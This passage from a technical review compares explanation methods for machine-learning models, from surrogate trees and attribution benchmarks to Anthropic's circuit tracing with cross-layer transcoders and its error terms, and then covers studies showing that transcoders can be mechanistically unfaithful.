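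The better predictions did not always require a longer explanation. SPEX used an average of 82 terms for the longest reviews, far fewer than the number of words in them, and 370 for the shortest.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, come closer to comparing trees with attributions. They fitted boosted trees to masked outputs, as described earlier, and extracted the most important interactions. They then tested how well these interactions predicted the outputs for 1,000 new masks per input, compared with an additive model fitted by LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Across four datasets, predictions from the interactions were about 15 to 25 percent more faithful, and they kept improving with more training masks after the additive model had stopped improving. About 200 terms matched the fidelity of the full set. Both explanations were local,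 so the experiment does not show how faithful a single tree distilled from a whole dataset would be.

A local tree can also have perfect fidelity for a limited set of inputs. *LIMEtree* (2020) replaces each leaf's prediction with the original model's output for an input that represents the leaf. The tree is then exact for these representative inputs but may still have errors for others in the same leaf. In the three-leaf tree for f, the leaf for x2 = 0 contains (0,0) and (1,0) and predicts 0.5. Changing that prediction to 0 makes the tree exact at (0,0) but doubles its error at (1,0).

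*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models that agree on ordinary inputs also agree on altered ones. The researchers used existing language models as stand-ins for one another instead of training simpler surrogates. They had eleven models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, then measured how removing each sentence changed each model's confidence. They measured agreement between each pair of models with r², the squared correlation, which ignores scale. The median r² was 0.72 for the outputs but only 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence.

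Much of the agreement on outputs came from the models giving the same answers. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 among the rest. Much of the overall score came from the difference between these two groups, as with the one-split tree. When both models in a pair answered correctly, the gap between agreement on outputs and agreement on effects could reverse.

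### Tests with known answers

Another way to test an explanation is to build a model that depends on known features. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds and dogs after placing every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified pictures of sky or bamboo with no animals in them with 97 percent accuracy, so a faithful explanation should highlight the background.

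One study compared attributions from 15 methods with a mask that covered only the background. It used an image similarity measure that is close to 0 for random attributions and 1 for a perfect match. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, Input times Gradient 0.69, LRP with the ε-rule 0.65, LIME 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, scored 0.075.

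A second mask, which weighted the background by each method's own attributions for the background without the animal, changed the ranking completely, and VarGrad came first with 0.98. Unlike the first mask, which treats every part of the background as equally important, this one allows some parts to matter more than others, but it also compares each method partly with itself.

In a separate study, 54 people saw attributions and predictions for models that recognised dog breeds, and rated from 1 to 5 whether each model was ready for sale. For a normal model, the median ratings were 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. People were more certain in rejecting a model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. So even when attributions reveal a fault, people may not act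 on them.

A model trained on artificial data may not follow the rule that produced the data, as 7·x1, 7·x2 and f showed on the correlated data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on busy backgrounds and treats the shape as the correct explanation, because its networks classify about 99 percent of the test images correctly. But a network could tell a square from a circle by one corner, and then highlighting the whole shape would be wrong.

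*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing artificial data with handcrafted models, whose calculations are known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) extends tests with known answers to time series and to individual predictions on tabular data. Earlier tests on tabular data had known answers only for the overall importance of features.

Tests on a model whose formula is known can show whether a method credits a feature that the model ignores, but not whether (3, 4) or (5, 6) is right for f, because that choice depends on how one wants to treat the interaction.

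### Can people predict the model's output?

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's output. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the input. People take each test with and without explanations, and the difference in their accuracy measures the explanations' effect. For text, none of the five kinds of explanation tested clearly improved forward simulation.

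*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compared attributions directly with a surrogate. It asked 173 people to predict whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake, and then to edit the review to lower the model's confidence. Participants could see the model's output change as they typed. They saw explanations for 20 training reviews but not for 10 test reviews.

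For BERT, a neural network, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from Integrated Gradients. Arora and colleagues also distilled BERT into a linear student using 13,700 additional reviews, and the student agreed with BERT on 88.2 percent of them. Two more groups saw highlights based on the student's weights, and one of these two groups also saw the 20 words with the largest weights for each class.

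| Explanation | Predicted BERT's output correctly | Fall in confidence, test reviews (points) | Classification changed, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's predictions. On the test reviews, only the combination of weights and word lists clearly helped people change BERT's output. The weights alone seemed to help, but with about 25 people per group, the difference was not statistically significant.

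The surrogate may have helped more because it is global. People had no explanations during the test, so they had to remember something that applied to other reviews. A list of words that BERT associates with fake reviews is useful for this, but highlights from one review may not be. Integrated Gradients did help while the explanations were visible, when people changed the classification of 23.6 percent of reviews, compared with 15.0 percent without an explanation. The student was a linear model, so the study does not show whether a distilled tree would help.

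Even simple models can be hard to simulate. Arora and colleagues cite a house-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not of one with eight.

Since such studies are slow and expensive, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) replaces people with another neural network. It trains this network to predict the original model's outputs with and without explanations, and uses the difference in accuracy as the score. But the network has the same architecture as the original and can learn from far more examples than a person would read, so it may benefit from patterns in the explanations that people would not notice.

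## Replacement models with error terms in language models

Researchers can also combine surrogates and attributions within a single network. They train sparse, more readable components to imitate some of a language model's layers, then calculate attributions between those components. Because the imitation is imperfect, they add error terms to make up the difference.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed version of this method and applies it to an 18-layer research model and to the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku.

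### Transcoders

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. After each attention layer, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so a list of the active neurons is hard to interpret.

A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP. It takes the same input and learns to predict the MLP's output, but it has many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are called features, although they are internal to the model and not inputs to it. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to the word "digital", for example, and another might make the model more likely to output "basketball".

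Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, which covers all the MLPs at once. Its features at layer ℓ have the activations

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ · x^ℓ),

where x^ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and W_enc^ℓ is a matrix of learned weights. JumpReLU returns its input if it exceeds a learned threshold and 0 otherwise. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) · a^ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ.

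In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at layer 3 can contribute to the MLP outputs at layer 3 and every later layer. Language models often repeat nearly the same feature in consecutive layers, and the transcoder can represent the whole series with one feature. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

### Error terms

A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of all its MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues ran such models on varied text, using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, to exclude trivial predictions. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in about 50 percent of cases. An error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can compound.

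To explain a particular prompt, they build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (the weights in each attention layer). Hold these constant.
2. Do the same for the denominators in the normalisation layers.
3. For every layer and token, add the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's prediction, as a constant.

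The constants in step 3 are the error terms. They are residuals like those of a surrogate tree, but with one vector for each layer and token instead of one number for the final output. With them, all the replacement model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly on this prompt.

In the running example, suppose a network adds x1 and 2·x2 directly to its output, and an MLP contributes the interaction. A transcoder for this MLP has learned one feature, with input x1 + x2 and a threshold of 1.5. The feature is active only at (1,1), where its activation is 2, and it adds 1.5 times its activation to the output. The transcoder therefore contributes 3 at (1,1), where the MLP contributes 4, so an exact match requires an error term of 1.

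| Model | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Replacement model without error term | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Local replacement model for (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The error term corrects the output at (1,1) but makes it wrong at the other three inputs, where the transcoder was already right. If the transcoder had learned nothing, the error term would be 4 and the output at (1,1) would still be the correct 7. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but diverges from it further away.

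### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model arrives at its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the rate at which the target's input changes with it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the calculation as a gradient multiplied by the source's output, so each edge is Input times Gradient for one step of the computation. As in LRP for transformers, treating attention patterns and denominators as constants keeps the sums from going wrong.

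With these held constant, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The cross-layer transcoder also has no biases that would contribute to a feature's input. The edges into a feature therefore sum exactly to its input before the threshold is applied.

In the example at (1,1), the edges into the feature are 1 from x1 and 1 from x2, which sum to its input of 2. The edges into the output are 1 from x1, 2 from x2, 3 from the feature and 1 from the error term, which sum to 7. Tracing the feature's 3 points back to the inputs adds 1.5 to each, so x1 gets 2.5 and x2 gets 3.5. The attributions are complete relative to zero only when the error term's 1 point is included, because the inputs account for 6 of the 7 points.

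*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, states that if the transcoders make no errors and the graph includes every path, each node's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its incoming edges. Otherwise, one can add error nodes to cover the difference.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refuses a misspelled, erratically capitalized request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show what in the request led to the refusal, even though its edges still sum correctly.

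### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of error. For both, they first take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights of the edges into each node to sum to 1. The influence of one node on another is then the sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its edge weights.

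The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

In the example, 6 of the 7 points entering the output trace back to x1 and x2, so the replacement score is 6/7, or 0.86. For the completeness score, the output has a share of 6/7 and a weight of 1, and the feature has a share of 1 and a weight of 3/7, so the weighted average is 0.90. If half of the feature's input came from another error node, the replacement score would fall to 0.64 and the completeness score to 0.75. The completeness score falls less because it gives partial credit for the feature's edge to the output.

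This completeness score measures how much of the total attribution comes from nodes that a person could interpret. It differs from completeness as defined earlier, which requires attributions to have the right total. Attributions in the local replacement model always meet that requirement, however large the errors are.

On one prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score penalizes long chains of features most, because an error anywhere in a chain lowers the score, and cross-layer features shorten the chains.

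The full graphs can have millions of edges, so people read pruned versions in which the omitted nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning leaves 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default setting leaves 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making the graphs, says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took.

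### The missing attention patterns

Neither score measures what the method loses by holding attention constant. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question without showing how the model picked out 1945 as the correct year.

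One possible remedy is to replace the attention layers too. Lorsa is a sparse replacement for attention, but many of its parameters never become active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) initialized Lorsa's weights in the directions that the original attention layers use, which left far fewer parameters inactive and improved the reconstruction.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

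A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its implications by changing features inside the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the path for the approximate size mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as would be expected if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

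These tests are less strict than they appear. The researchers held attention patterns constant during the interventions as well, so a feature's direct effect on the next feature was almost certain to match the graph, and only the effects further along the chain really tested it. They also changed groups of features together, often had to push activations well below zero to get a clear effect, and typically chose the layer where the intervention worked best.

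They also removed each feature in turn over 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model, the resulting changes in activations one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers.

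Larger transcoders reproduced the model's activations more accurately but appeared to match its responses to changes slightly less well. Lower reconstruction error therefore does not reliably indicate greater mechanistic faithfulness, even between two versions of the same surrogate.

### The right output from a different computation

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can predict a layer's outputs accurately and still compute them differently. The layer in his example returns the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

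yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on mostly random inputs learns almost exactly the original layer's neurons. Olah then repeats one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it makes up 5 percent of the data. The transcoder now learns an extra feature, absent from the original layer, that recognises p as a whole and outputs p.

Memorising p reduces the sparsity penalty because the memorised feature processes p alone, while the original mechanism needs three active features, one for each 1. Olah finds that memorised features appear when the data point is repeated often enough and the penalty is strong enough.

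Suppose the memorised feature computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. At p, it correctly returns 1 for all three. If x1 falls to 0.5, it returns 0.5 for all three on its own, but the correct outputs are 0.5, 1 and 1. An attribution graph built on this feature would show the second output depending on x1. The error term would be zero at p, so nothing in the graph would reveal the mistake.

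Olah's proposed remedy is Jacobian matching. A layer's Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. At p, the true layer has a rate of 1 between each input and its own output and 0 elsewhere, while the memorised feature has a rate of 1 between every pair of the first three inputs and outputs. Training can penalise the difference,

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

which a program can estimate cheaply by multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors instead of calculating them in full. In the toy example, the penalty removed the memorised feature, though some of the other features remained slightly distorted.

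Olah calls the note very preliminary and mentions two problems. A transcoder might match the Jacobian using barely active features, without learning the right mechanism. A perfect match also may not be desirable, because real neurons help represent several concepts at once, which adds small, unimportant terms to the Jacobian.

### Skipped steps

Olah also points out that replacing a model one layer at a time limits how far the replacement's mechanisms can diverge from the original's. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint, because an early feature can directly predict the output of a much later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for ICML 2026, shows that they can therefore skip steps in the original model's computation. A post of the same name gives the details.

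The test network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1. It determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. With enough pressure for sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its eight active features formed a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four combinations that make the statement true. A graph of this transcoder goes straight from the inputs to the answer, although cutting the connection between the original network's two layers makes that network fail. Separate transcoders for each layer found both steps.

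The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of all of a feature's output vectors. A feature that adds a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of √9 = 3, while nine separate features with one such vector each have a total of 9. The post proposes adding up the lengths layer by layer instead, which would remove this advantage. It also suggests letting each feature contribute only to the next few layers. A commenter who tried a version of the first idea on the language model Qwen 3 saw little difference in how features were distributed across layers.

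It is harder to tell how often this happens in real language models, because nobody knows the correct mechanism. On GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained jointly under one combined loss, had similar numbers in every layer. Another example in the post is Gemma 2's completion of the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows a list of verbs. The separate transcoders have features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active in 11 of 20 other texts with such lists and none of 20 texts without them. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling". The cross-layer transcoder has no equivalent features, and its graph looks like simple memorisation. According to the post, the cross-layer version could be the correct one in this case.

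One commenter objects that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, so the test should include values other than 1 and −1. The reply is that two networks could multiply any two numbers correctly by different methods, so an explanation that describes the wrong method could be behaviourally faithful but not mechanistically faithful. The commenter's standard is enough for predicting the model's behaviour, but not for checking whether the model carries out the steps it claims to.

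### Error size and fidelity in later models

The errors remain large. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, train transcoders that keep a fixed total number of features active for each token and learn how to distribute them among the layers. The table compares their results with those of Ameisen and colleagues. Figures for different language models are only roughly comparable, because the data and possibly the exact error measure also differ.

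| Language model | Features in transcoder | Active per token | Unexplained share of MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, JumpReLU | 1.2 million | 452 | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Cross-Layer TopK | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

On Qwen3, the new method has a smaller error with fewer active features, and its graphs have higher replacement and completeness scores. In the JumpReLU version, 41 percent of the features had stopped responding to anything, compared with 3 percent in the new method. The error also varies widely between layers, which an average hides. With an equal number of active features in each layer, the unexplained share was below 4 percent in the last layer but above 40 percent in layers 15 to 19.

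These results only partly support the concern about skipped steps. Both cross-layer versions used the most features in the middle of the network, not at the start as in GPT-2. But the new version had only 0.9 active features per token in the last layer, partly because earlier features already accounted for some of that layer's output.

A graph can score well despite errors of this size. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for cross-layer transcoders, reports that its transcoders explain about 70 to 80 percent of the variance on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. In the example above, the transcoder missed a quarter of the MLP's contribution but had a replacement score of 0.86, because x1 and x2 also affect the output directly.

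Agreement on the next token varies even more. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that a replacement model for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. The test used prompts from the paper's own task, while Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy predictions, so the two figures are not evidence that fidelity has improved since 2025. The paper concludes from its result that poor transcoders are not the reason it found no mechanism for extracting information in this model. High agreement makes that explanation less likely, but a replacement model could agree just as often even if its transcoders skipped steps in the original model's computation.

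### Neurons and other alternatives

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question how much transcoders add to the neurons they replace. They examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features closely match a single MLP neuron in both their input and output weights. In the later layers, about half of the features active at any time match a neuron in this way.

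They then built a replacement model from the neurons themselves, keeping only the most active ones in each layer and training a linear correction to the layer's output. This model reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders learn therefore reduces reconstruction error without affecting the model's behaviour. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures, which agrees with Ameisen and colleagues' earlier finding that transcoders outperform neurons.

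The features that match neurons also account for most of the agreement between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that only these features recur when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start, but their counts show that some others do too. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. In one with a million features, 22,000 recurred, and fewer than half of those matched a neuron. Still, about 99 percent of the larger transcoder's unmatched features did not recur, so a second training run could produce a graph with mostly different nodes.

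The remaining features have some use. For 76 percent of the two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself, while hardly any neuron did. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that changing the training can turn these features into combinations of a few neurons with little loss of accuracy.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, on a network whose true features are known. The output vectors that the transcoders recovered had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from those same activations. Transcoders therefore recovered this network's mechanism better than sparse autoencoders did, but still far from exactly.

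*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposed successor, a sparse mixture of linear transforms, in which each component applies a simple linear map and is active for only a few inputs. Gao and colleagues (2025) instead train the language model itself with most of its weights set to zero, so that people can read its circuits without a surrogate. Finding a circuit in such a model still involves pruning it to the parts that one task needs. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the model's actual computation.
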